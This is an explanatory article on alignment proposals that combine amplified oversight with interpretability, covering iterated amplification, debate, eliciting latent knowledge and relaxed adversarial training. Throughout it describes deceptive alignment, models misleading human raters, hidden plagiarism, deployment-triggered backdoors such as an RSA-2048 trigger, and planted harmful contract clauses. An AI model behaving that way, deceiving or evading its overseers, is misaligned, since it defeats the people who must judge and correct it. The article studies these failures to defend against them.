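# Alignment proposals that combine amplified oversight with transparency tools

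## What are amplified oversight and transparency tools?

Amplified oversight, also called scalable oversight, is a family of methods in which AI systems help people judge an AI model's work when they could not judge it unaided. Transparency tools, which come from interpretability research, are used to inspect the computation inside a model. Both are part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. Between 2016 and 2020, Paul Christiano, who was at OpenAI for part of that time, and Evan Hubinger, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute by 2020, developed proposals that combine the two. In these proposals, an overseer (a person, a model or both) judges the model being trained. The overseer has AI help in judging the model's answers and uses transparency tools to examine how the model produced them.

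### The limit of human ratings

The proposals respond to a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In RLHF, human raters score or compare a model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Correctness affects training only through the raters' judgment, so if a wrong answer looks right to a hurried rater, training encourages more answers like it. Raters also see only the outputs, so two models that reach the same answer in different ways get the same score.

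Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tried to measure how far approval and correctness can diverge. They trained two small language models with RLHF and asked people to check the outputs, allowing three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten minutes for a computer program. Across three set-ups, approval rose by 9.4, 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one of the question-answering set-ups, the raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after.

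These numbers are in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. In a LessWrong post of the same title, they add that they do not question the general point that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. But this experiment can't establish how much those incentives affect ordinary training.

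Ratings can also fail without anyone being misled, because some work is too long or too hard to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, gives the example of a model that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify even one. But a second model, trained to find flaws, could point to a few suspect lines, which a person can judge quickly. The plan's standard is that the feedback should be as good as that of a person who understood all the model's reasons for the output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision.

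### Amplification

Many of the combined proposals build on iterated amplification, a method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei set out and tested on small problems in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018).

Suppose a person has to identify the largest risks in carrying out a design described in a hundred-page document. She cannot keep the whole document in her head, so she asks several copies of a model M narrower questions: which parts depend on a single supplier, which deadlines depend on earlier ones being met, and what happens if the cooling fails. She weighs their answers and writes her own. The person and the copies together make up the amplified system, Amp(M). Developers then train M to give Amp(M)'s final answer directly, without splitting up the question. This gives her a better assistant, and the cycle repeats with the new M.

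At first M answers at random and is no help, so it starts by learning to copy the answers she can give alone. After that the gains can compound, as in one of the five toy tasks from the 2018 experiments. M is given a fixed shuffle of 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. If M can already answer for 32 repetitions, Amp(M) can answer for 64 by using M twice, first to find where the item is after 32 and then to find where an item in that position ends up after 32 more. Starting from a single shuffle, six such doublings reach 64.

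Amplification learned all five tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on the true answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples from the expert of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. But the "expert" was a hard-coded algorithm, and the tasks were ones that an algorithm can split cleanly. The whole method depends on people being able to split real questions this way, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can.

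If M imitated perfectly and the cycle ran forever, it would settle on a model that gives the same answers as its own amplified version:

M = Amp(M)

Christiano described this limit in 2016 and named it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as she would if she had the same machine. Written out in full, this is an enormous tree of people who pass subquestions down and answers back up. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that real training would reach HCH only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. HCH is still a useful target, because only people do the thinking in the tree, and one can ask which people and which instructions would make it trustworthy. It might be that none would, if errors or bad policies spread from branch to branch.

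The equation M = Amp(M) determines a definite set of answers only if the subquestions keep getting easier, down to ones that a person can answer alone. If the person forwards every question to the model unchanged and repeats its answer, any model satisfies the equation.

### Debate and recursive reward modeling

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two models compete for a human judge's verdict. Each model answers the question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that said the most useful true thing. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, not survey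 every destination. The method relies on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In theory, with perfect players, a judge limited to polynomial-time computation could decide any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to go well beyond what such a judge could solve or check alone. In their first experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak classifier, and its accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later results are mixed. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker judge model directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

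Recursive reward modeling keeps the reward model of RLHF and adds assistants to help the rater. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes that a user first train an agent on a task she can judge herself. That agent then helps her judge a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. To train an agent that writes fantasy novels, she would have assistants summarize the plot, follow the characters' development and check the grammar, each of which is easier than writing the book. The assistants might also interpret the internals of the agent in training, so the proposal already included a role for transparency. Leike and colleagues regard the method as a form of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. They leave open whether an early assistant's mistakes would grow as they pass up the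 chain.

### Outer, inner and deceptive alignment

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all aim to improve the signal that trains the model, but a model may still learn the wrong objective from a good signal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer alignment and inner alignment to separate the two problems. Outer alignment concerns whether we would want a model to pursue the objective used in training. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained model pursues that objective or another one that looked the same in training. The paper defined the inner problem for models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, but the basic difficulty also occurs in much simpler systems.

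The simple video game CoinRun has become a standard illustration. The player runs through a level, dodging obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. The agent became good at the game, but when the researchers moved the coin to random places, it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

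Better judging of the training runs could not have prevented this. The reward was correct, because the agent received it only for getting the coin. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so even a perfect judge would have given an agent the top score whether its goal was to get the coin or to reach that end.

The score on new levels can also mislead by suggesting partial success. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels with a moved coin, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The trained agent often picked up the coin because it was in the way. The small difference may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

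Varying the coin's position during training can fix this failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. This works well when the developers know which feature of the training levels to vary, as they did here because they had set up the coincidence themselves. For a system that writes contracts or runs a computer network, nobody has a list of such coincidences, and an overseer can only rate behaviour in situations that someone has thought to produce.

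Deceptive alignment is a worse version of the same problem, in which the model behaves well in training because it expects to benefit later. Hubinger and colleagues explain it with a toy example on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards an agent for going to corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. Only the first two of five episodes are training. If the agent goes to B during training, the training process changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the remaining three. An agent that knows these rules therefore does best by going to A until training ends. More generally, waiting is the better strategy whenever more than one episode follows training.

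The example assumes a lot about the agent, which must care about what happens after its parameters change, understand what the training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point. Hubinger and colleagues list these as necessary conditions and distinguish whether they are possible from whether they are likely. If all of them hold, good behaviour in training is no longer evidence of a good goal. The CoinRun agent would at least have revealed its goal on the first level with a moved coin, whereas a deceptive agent has a reason to pass any test that it recognizes as a test.

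### What transparency tools inspect

Transparency tools provide a different kind of evidence, taken from the computation itself. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers search these for features, which are patterns that correspond to something meaningful, such as the language of a text or the presence of a coin on the screen. They also try to trace circuits, the connected parts of a network that turn some features into others and finally into an output. With a complete enough picture of the CoinRun agent's features and circuits, researchers could check whether anything in it steers towards the coin, without having to guess which new level would reveal this. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability will one day give an overseer information about a model's reasoning, but in April 2025 they considered the field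 too young to have done so.

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build a probe for dishonesty, researchers collect activations while the model gives honest answers and while it gives dishonest ones, and label them accordingly. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that w·a + b is positive for activations a from dishonest answers and negative for those from honest ones. This kind of probe is called linear, and fitting it means finding a direction in activation space that separates the two sets. A probe takes little compute to run, and researchers can build one without understanding how the model works. For the same reason, it shows only that the activations differ between the two sets, and that difference may not be dishonesty.

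In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters and over 90% on versions of these trained for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also found many separate directions that encoded the difference, from 20 in one model to nearly 100 in others, so deception in these models can't be tied to a single direction.

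It is less clear how well a probe detects kinds of deception it was not trained to detect. Wen and colleagues tested a probing method that had almost perfectly detected a planted fault in a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when its instructions contained a trigger. On their own RLHF-trained models, which had no planted fault, the method did no better than chance. The bugs that Chandna and colleagues report also cast doubt on this result, since it depends on the same training set-up.

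## Why would an overseer need to see inside the model?

An overseer can be more capable than a model and still misjudge its work. Amplification aims to keep the overseer ahead in general ability, but judging a particular answer may depend on a fact that the model has encountered and the overseer has not. Christiano described this in 2016 as the informed oversight problem.

### Informed oversight

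Agent A produces an output y, overseer B gives it a score B(y), and training pushes A towards outputs that score highly. The designers care about U(y), the real value of the output. Training on B's scores reliably favors outputs with high U(y) only if B(y) is at least as good an estimate of U(y) as A could make from everything it computed while producing y. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short reference article on the problem, points out that B may not meet this condition even when it is smarter than A, because A may reach y through reasoning that B never carries out.

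Christiano's example is plagiarism. A, the model being trained, has to write an original essay using a large library. B, the overseer, can use the same library but only has time to look at a small part of it for each essay. If A copies a chapter from an obscure book, B sees a good essay. A's computation contains the information that the text came from that book, but B would have to search the whole library to discover it. Training then favours copying whenever a copied passage reads better than what A could write. More intelligence doesn't help B much, since B could write a better essay than A and still not recognize the source.

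One remedy is to ask A for an explanation. Arbital gives one example where this works and one where it doesn't. In the first, A fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and B has to decide whether the entries belong to a correct full solution. A can prove that they do by showing the rest of the grid. In the second, A draws a picture of a cat that must not contain a hidden message. A could prove that there is a message by decoding it, but it has no short proof that there isn't one. Plagiarism poses the same problem. A can point to the book it copied, but it can't show that no such book exists, and an A that did copy has no incentive to mention it.

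Christiano considered rewarding A for candour by adding to B's score a measure of how informative A's explanation is. According to Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, this is difficult when a good explanation lowers the score for the action itself. A may then lose more by confessing than it gains from the bonus. The bonus also distorts A's choice of action, because A can raise it by doing things that take a lot of explaining. For example, an essay made of forty borrowed passages, each declared, might outscore an original one.

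B could instead look at A's computation directly, which would give it all the information that A had. But if A is a neural network, the fact that it copied a passage exists only as some pattern in its activations, and B has to know enough about how A works to find it. So the attempts to solve the problem with transparency failed because A has no reliable incentive to explain itself and B can't interpret the raw computation unaided.

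Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, tried to make up for very rare detection with very large penalties. Suppose an essay can earn at most 1 point, and B compares it with one book picked at random from a million. If B finds a match, A loses two million points. A copied essay then earns about 1 − 2 = −1 on average, so A scores better by writing its own. This only works if A correctly understands the scoring rule. A system that learned by trial and error might write hundreds of thousands of copied essays before B caught one. The penalty would also make A too cautious. To avoid accidentally matching a book it has never read, A would write about an obscure blog post rather than Shakespeare, because far more books have been written about Shakespeare. For more general misbehaviour, Saunders suggested that B check random locations in a record of A's memory, which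 again requires B to understand what it finds there.

B might also give a low score to anything it can't follow, but in a later discussion Christiano replied that this would sacrifice too much. Some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and he thinks it plausible that much intelligent human behaviour works this way. A developer who ruled out such actions would end up with a weaker system than a competitor who allowed them. If B instead rewards whatever seems to turn out well, A can gain by deceiving B about how things turned out. In Christiano's example, A defends a computer system, and B sees every bit that crosses the network and rewards A when no attack seems to have happened. A harmless-looking sequence of bits could still be an attack, and A might be able to tell when B could not.

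### Failures that training never triggers

In February 2018, Christiano addressed the problem that the CoinRun agent illustrates. Even with a fully informed overseer, a model may fail in a situation that never came up in training. One such failure in a powerful system could do irreversible damage, so he wanted some assurance about the worst case, which good average performance could not provide.

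Christiano separated benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the model handles something new incompetently, as when a contract-writing model drafts nonsense for an unfamiliar legal system. In a malign failure, the model uses its intelligence to do something bad. For example, it might work out that nobody will read page 3,000 of a contract and put a harmful clause there. He concentrated on malign failures because he thought a strong overseer could realistically recognize one from the model's input and output. This may require a solution to informed oversight, and it works much better if the overseer is considerably smarter than the model, which he hoped amplification would make possible. Somebody still has to find the inputs that cause malign failures, or show that there are none.

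In adversarial training, a second system searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers train the model on those inputs. But some failures will always be too hard for the search to find. Christiano imagines that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The tenth then takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. The real world is far more complex than any training procedure and will produce failures that the search never reached.

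Verification replaces the search for inputs that lead to bad behaviour with a proof that none exist. The proof needs an exact definition of bad behaviour, and nobody can write one for "catastrophe". Christiano suggested using a model of the overseer as the definition. Developers would need this model only during training, so it could be slow and careful. They would try to prove that the faster model being trained never does anything the slow one would classify as bad. Amplification could then extend the method by using each verified model to help build a trusted overseer for the next. Christiano did not think any of his workarounds for the missing definition was satisfactory alone.

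Transparency might reveal a failure before any input triggers it. Christiano illustrates this with aliens who raise humans in a simulation and select those who solve mathematical problems on request. After a few generations, every human they test solves every problem, so the aliens could conclude that humans are faithful mathematicians. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might find that the humans solve problems only because they believe they will die otherwise, and would stop at the first chance of escape.

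Christiano also argued that malign failures should leave traces that an overseer can look for. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in training, makes a part of the network intelligent only by improving what that part does on the training data, so a part that never does anything in training can't become intelligent. To hide a clause on page 3,000, the contract model would need some ability to judge who will read what, and considerable drafting skill. It must have used both during training, with different results because the conditions were different. An overseer might therefore find the machinery for the failure by studying the model on ordinary training data, without having to guess the situation that would trigger it. A benign failure may come from a missing ability, so it needn't leave similar traces. Christiano warned that this argument is extremely subtle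 and easy to get wrong without more precision.

Oversight and transparency depend on each other. The overseer needs transparency to learn what A knew about an output and to find dangerous behaviour that no output has yet shown. But deeply understanding what a model is thinking probably requires being much smarter than the model, so transparency tools would stop working for unaided humans as models improved. Christiano hoped that amplification would keep the overseer ahead of the model. In that case, research on models that people can still understand might remain useful for much stronger ones, because the overseer would have grown stronger too.

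An overseer that finds a failure can create data to train it away, though Christiano warned that repeated selection might first remove the failures the overseer can understand.

### Can transparency give a guarantee?

Rohin Shah, later first author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, objected that none of this is a guarantee. An adversary would have to find every way a model could fail, and it would be hard to know whether it had. Transparency tools make a model safer by exposing some failures, but probably nobody can show that they expose every possible failure in a form that people understand. He also objected that verification would require consulting the overseer's judgment an enormous number of times. The argument about traces in the training data seemed to him to assume that a model can't behave intelligently outside that data.

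Christiano denied that last assumption. He said that a model may well behave intelligently in new situations, but the parts that make it intelligent must have done something in training, because only training made them intelligent. Shah accepted this. Christiano also argued that the overseer's judgment would take only somewhat more compute to run than the model. Shah answered that the real difficulty was the number of queries. Christiano wasn't sure that this held in general. If the property is easy to satisfy (he mentioned one that even a random model has), while the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, then proving the property might add little to the compute needed for training.

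These replies make the project look less hopeless, but they don't provide the missing guarantee. Christiano claimed only that the three approaches were plausible and complementary, and had no convincing deal-breakers so far. Shah became significantly more optimistic after Christiano revised the argument. Shah had pictured people trying to understand the model, but in the revised version the tools are used by an overseer or adversary that grows along with the model. He still expected a guarantee to be hard to get, because even a method that worked in every observed case might have missed a problem that only a future event would trigger.

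The field has since come closer to Shah's position. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a growing reliance on defence in depth, which combines several techniques because no single one guarantees safety. How much protection this gives depends on whether the techniques fail under different conditions. This is a serious concern for the proposals here because the overseer relies partly on the tools' output. If that output is wrong, the overseer may make the same mistake, and the two then provide less protection than two independent checks would.

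### An overseer that knows what the model knows

Informed oversight would be solved if the overseer knew everything the model knows. Christiano tried to define this condition, which he called ascription universality, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019).

He first needed a way to describe what a computation "believes". Asking it isn't enough, since it may be unable to answer or may answer dishonestly. So he allows any reasonable method of attributing beliefs to it. If a chess program moves a rook, one can assume it is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 had the number been composite, one can credit it with knowing that 113327 is prime. A method is reasonable as long as the interpretation doesn't do the difficult reasoning itself. For example, it would be unreasonable to credit a program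 that always prints "yes" with knowing a difficult theorem.

Christiano then compares two sets of beliefs, E₁ and E₂, from the standpoint of an observer with beliefs E. The first set dominates the second if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

In words, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, her best estimate of X is what she expects E₁'s estimate to be. Suppose E₁ belongs to the overseer and E₂ to the model, and they disagree about a computer design. The overseer gives it a 90% chance of being safe, while the model's computation implies only 20%. If the overseer dominates the model, the observer still estimates 90%, which requires her to be confident that the overseer has already taken into account the reasons for the model's lower estimate. An overseer is ascription universal if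 its beliefs dominate those of every computation it might have to judge, however one ascribes beliefs to that computation. Since no fixed overseer could do this for arbitrarily complex computations, Christiano lets the overseer's resources grow with the computation, ideally by only a little more than the computation itself needs.

With such an overseer, the plagiarism problem disappears. If the model's computation contains the fact that a passage came from a certain book, the overseer knows it too and can lower the score. A model that proposes a computer with a hidden backdoor gains nothing, because the overseer will know about any backdoor the model can rely on. More generally, if the overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of that action's value, a model that maximizes reward picks action a over action b only when the overseer thinks a is better. We trust the overseer's beliefs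 over the model's and over our own, so we must also think a is better.

That argument covers only situations like those in training. A model might be disposed to turn harmful after some rare event without having any current "belief" about what it would do then, so an overseer that shared all its current beliefs would learn nothing from them about the danger. This is why Christiano's later proposals also have an adversary describe kinds of situation, called pseudo-inputs, in which the model might fail. Hubinger noticed a similar gap. If training turned a search for ways to betray the overseer into something like a table of ready-made responses, the finished model would no longer be searching, and nobody would attribute beliefs to a table. So the overseer would have to dominate the whole training process as well as the final model.

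The definition also depends on the observer, who must think that the overseer knows every fact she knows. A debate judged by one person may therefore count as universal for that person but not for a colleague. Christiano regarded this as a flaw that a better definition should remove.

Transparency matters when building such an overseer. Idealized versions, such as a debate between perfect players, assume unlimited skill at finding the right consideration, but a practical overseer needs hints from the model it is judging. Christiano's candidates include debaters who share the model's weights and activations, and HCH equipped with interpretability tools that show the model's reasoning and how it relates to the training data. He did not think any of these was plausibly universal without further ideas.

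In one of his examples, a model predicts events in a room by simulating every atom in it. Alice and Bob are in the room, and the simulation in some sense contains the facts about what they are doing. But it has no variable labelled "Alice", so an overseer has to discover which patterns of atoms correspond to her before it can learn from the simulation what she is doing.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

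Finding that correspondence became a research problem of its own, known as ELK. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set it out in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's many locks, sensors and moving parts. It includes a predictor, which takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show. People judge from the predicted video whether the result is good, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they like best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look perfect, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the picture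 and the theft in some form.

The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers can train it on cases that people understand completely and hope that it also answers honestly in other cases. Two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds there. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video. As long as people judge the training cases correctly, the two give the same answers and get the same score. When the thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people make even a few mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator gets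 the better score because it copies the mistakes.

The natural response is to make human judges better informed, which is the purpose of amplified oversight. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling all work as intended and that AI assistants honestly teach people as much as they can, but they still find a case in which this approach fails. The assistants improve human understanding through something like ordinary science, by proposing and testing ideas that people can follow. The predictor learns through gradient descent, which may reach some facts with far less computation. Suppose the vault's system corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting an effect in transistors that neither people nor their assistants have discovered. Even the best-informed human judge will be fooled, and a reporter that simulates her will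 give the same wrong answer. More assistance might give people the missing knowledge, but it could cost much more than training the original system, and the researchers wanted a method that adds little to that cost.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concludes that training needs to take into account how the reporter computes its answers as well as what it answers. One option is to penalize complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary may grow with the predictor while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator. The paper considers penalizing computation time more promising, because a translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while a simulator has to reason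 from the video afresh. This works only if the training questions are hard enough to make that reasoning require a lot of computation, and the paper could not show that such a set of questions exists.

Another approach is to compare the reporter's answers across situations. If it reports tampering where a person would notice it, but denies tampering in a nearly identical situation where a person would not, it is probably simulating a person. However, a capable enough simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent, and the researchers found no proof that this would be harder than answering honestly.

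They were asking for a method that works in every case they could imagine, however unlikely. The failures they describe are possibilities, and they accept that ordinary training on easy questions might produce an honest reporter. They also make one substantial optimistic assumption. As *core assumptions of elk*, a LessWrong post, puts it, the predictor must share our concept of the diamond in some sense, however alien the rest of its thinking is. Otherwise there may be no difference, in human terms, between translating its knowledge and simulating a person, and the problem has no solution.

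Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. No such solution seems to have been in use by 2025, since the concession that Dung and Mai described that October is inconsistent with having a method known to work in the worst case. Probes have the same problem because a probe is in effect a very simple reporter. The probes that Boxo and colleagues trained on deceptive and honest arguments might have learned to detect what the model represents as true, or only what a person would recognize as deceptive. Accuracy on examples that people can already judge does not distinguish between these possibilities.

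## How does relaxed adversarial training work?

In relaxed adversarial training, developers train a model to lower an overseer's estimate of how likely it is to behave unacceptably, including in situations that nobody can create during training. Ordinary adversarial training requires an adversary to find an input on which the model fails. Christiano proposed relaxing this requirement by letting the adversary describe a kind of situation instead. Hubinger developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). At the time, he thought it was the most promising approach to inner alignment.

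### A minimum standard of behaviour

The method needs a standard of behaviour that is much easier to meet than good performance. Christiano called it acceptability and set two conditions for it. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, we should be happy with it. Second, requiring a model to always behave acceptably shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes and returning a blank page are acceptable, but planting a harmful clause in a contract is not.

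Developers could add acceptability to the reward, and Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this. But it would only produce good behaviour on average in situations like those in training, and the model could still learn a different objective, as the CoinRun agent did. So he wanted a separate penalty that also covers behaviour outside the training data.

### Situations that nobody can produce

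Christiano illustrated the difficulty with RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. It is the product of two primes, which nobody knew in 2019. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those primes. The model can easily recognize them by multiplying them together, but an adversary has to factor RSA-2048 to produce an input that triggers the bad behaviour. The adversary could therefore fail even if it understood the model perfectly. If someone publishes the factors after the model is deployed, the model may encounter them and misbehave.

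The same thing can happen with any trigger that is easier to recognize than to create. A model might behave well until its input shows that the year is 2030. An adversary can type that date but can't supply the news that would make it convincing. The trigger might also be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. Nobody knows whether such a proof exists, whereas RSA-2048 is known to have factors, so an adversary could not even show that a triggering input is possible.

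Christiano's solution is the pseudo-input, a description that is true of some situations and false of others. For example, the adversary can write "The input contains the factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors, and the overseer can then examine what the model would do if that were true.

Christiano also set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It should still be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if a model fails on any, the adversary should find one easily. Allowing a wider range of pseudo-inputs makes the second condition easier to meet but the first harder. An adversary limited to complete, concrete inputs can't find the RSA failure. But if any description is allowed, the adversary can propose "a situation in which this model tries to kill everyone", and no model could pass that test because the description already contains the bad behaviour. Christiano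 therefore wanted to allow descriptions of what an input contains and exclude descriptions of how the model responds.

### The penalty

Hubinger treats the model M as a function from situations to actions, where a situation can be any question and an action can be a text. Amp(M), the person with M's help, acts first as the adversary, Adv, and proposes a pseudo-input:

Adv(M) = Amp(M)(on which pseudo-input is M most likely to act unacceptably?)

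It then acts as the checker, C, and judges a pseudo-input α, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no:

C(M, α) = Amp(M)(is M unacceptable on α?)

The penalty L is the checker's answer about the adversary's proposal:

L = C(M, Adv(M))

Developers train M to perform its ordinary task and reduce this penalty at the same time. In the version in Hubinger's 2020 overview, the ordinary task is to imitate Amp(M), so the amplified model both provides the answers that M learns to give and judges whether M is safe.

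In the RSA case, Amp(M) might inspect M and find a part that multiplies pairs of numbers from the input and compares the result with RSA-2048. As the adversary, it proposes the pseudo-input "the input contains the factors". As the checker, it follows the computation from the point where the comparison succeeds and sees that it leads to a harmful action. The penalty is 1, and training changes M until the checker answers no. Amp(M) can do this without factoring RSA-2048, but it has to find the comparison among M's parameters and understand what depends on it.

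This first version has two weaknesses. Someone has to draw the line between fair and unfair pseudo-inputs. And the penalty is the same for a failure that will probably happen next week as for one that will almost certainly never happen. Hubinger deals with both by using probabilities:

P(unacceptable) ≈ max over α of P(α) × P(unacceptable | α)

All three probabilities refer to situations the model will meet in deployment. P(α) is the chance that such a situation fits the description α, and P(unacceptable | α) is the chance that the model behaves unacceptably when the situation fits α. The adversary proposes a pseudo-input, Amp(M) estimates both probabilities for it, and the new penalty is their product.

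For example, suppose the adversary considers two pseudo-inputs for the contract model. The first is a contract so long that nobody will read all of it. Such contracts make up 1% of requests, and the model would plant a harmful clause in 30% of them. The second is a contract that gives the model control of a bank account. These make up only 0.1% of requests, but the model would misbehave in 90% of them.

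0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003

0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009

The adversary would choose the bank account under the first version, because the model is most likely to misbehave there, but it chooses the long contract under the new one, because that will cause more than three times as many failures. If training reduces the long contract's 30% to below 9%, its product falls below 0.0009 and the bank account becomes the worst case.

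The weighting also makes the rule about unfair descriptions less important. An adversary can still propose a bizarre situation, but if Amp(M) gives it a very low probability of occurring, the product will be tiny. If the adversary proposes "a situation in which M is unacceptable", the second factor is 1 and the first is the probability of unacceptable behaviour, which is what the overseer wanted to know.

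The product can't be larger than the true probability of unacceptable behaviour, because it counts only failures that fit α. In the example, the two kinds of contract together cause failures in up to 0.39% of requests, while the penalty counts only 0.3%. Hubinger wrote that the approximation is exact only if α covers all the failures and nothing else. A commenter pointed out that α only has to include all the failures, so "any situation at all" would also work.

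Hubinger gives two reasons for using an adversary instead of having the overseer estimate the total directly. First, a specific pseudo-input directs the overseer to something it can check. Second, developers can reward the adversary separately for finding situations where failure is likely. They could also make the adversary a separate system with a much narrower task, such as proving theorems of the form "if α holds, there is an input on which M fails". Such a system might see too little data to learn complicated deception, so it would be easier to trust, but developers would then have to establish that it was safe too.

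It is also unclear what a probability means when the question has a definite answer that nobody has worked out, such as what a fixed program does on a certain input. Hubinger's remedy is to ask Amp(M) for the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the buyer if B is false. The price at which the buyer expects to break even is the probability of A given B.

Another commenter noted that the situations a model encounters in deployment depend partly on which model training produces. If training removes a failure, the situation that would have triggered it may become more or less likely, which changes what the adversary should have proposed. One way to handle this is to estimate what would happen if training stopped now and developers deployed the current model.

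### How far testing alone can go

Relaxed adversarial training is worth doing only if it gives more assurance than watching the model behave well for a long time. Hubinger calculates what an overseer could conclude from watching the model this way, without looking inside it.

Suppose the model has behaved acceptably in all n steps of training and will take m steps in deployment. Each step has the same unknown probability p of being acceptable, independently of the others. At the start, the overseer considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. A run of n acceptable steps has probability pⁿ, so after seeing one, the overseer gives each value of p a weight of (n+1)pⁿ, where the factor n+1 makes the weights add up to 1. The probability that the next m steps are all acceptable is the average of pᵐ under these weights:

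∫₀¹ pᵐ (n+1)pⁿ dp = (n+1)/(m+n+1)

The probability of at least one failure is what remains:

1 − (n+1)/(m+n+1) = m/(m+n+1)

With a million training steps and ten thousand deployment steps, this is 10,000/1,010,001, or about 1%. It rises to about 50% for a million deployment steps and 91% for ten million. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since it makes a model that fails half the time as likely as one that fails one time in a thousand. But a widely used system could easily take more steps in deployment than in training. Continuing to train it after release doesn't help by itself, because n is the number of steps in which people can recover from a failure, and m is the number in which they can't.

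Catastrophe is less likely if a single failure does no lasting harm. If a catastrophe requires d separate failures, its probability is roughly the probability of one failure raised to the power d. With a 1% chance of one failure, the chance of two is about one in ten thousand. It is lower still if the failures must be consecutive.

However, the calculation assumes that steps in deployment are like steps in training. A deceptive model deliberately breaks this assumption by looking for signs that it is in deployment and acting differently when it finds them. For example, if it misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a million acceptable steps without those factors are no evidence of how it will act when they appear.

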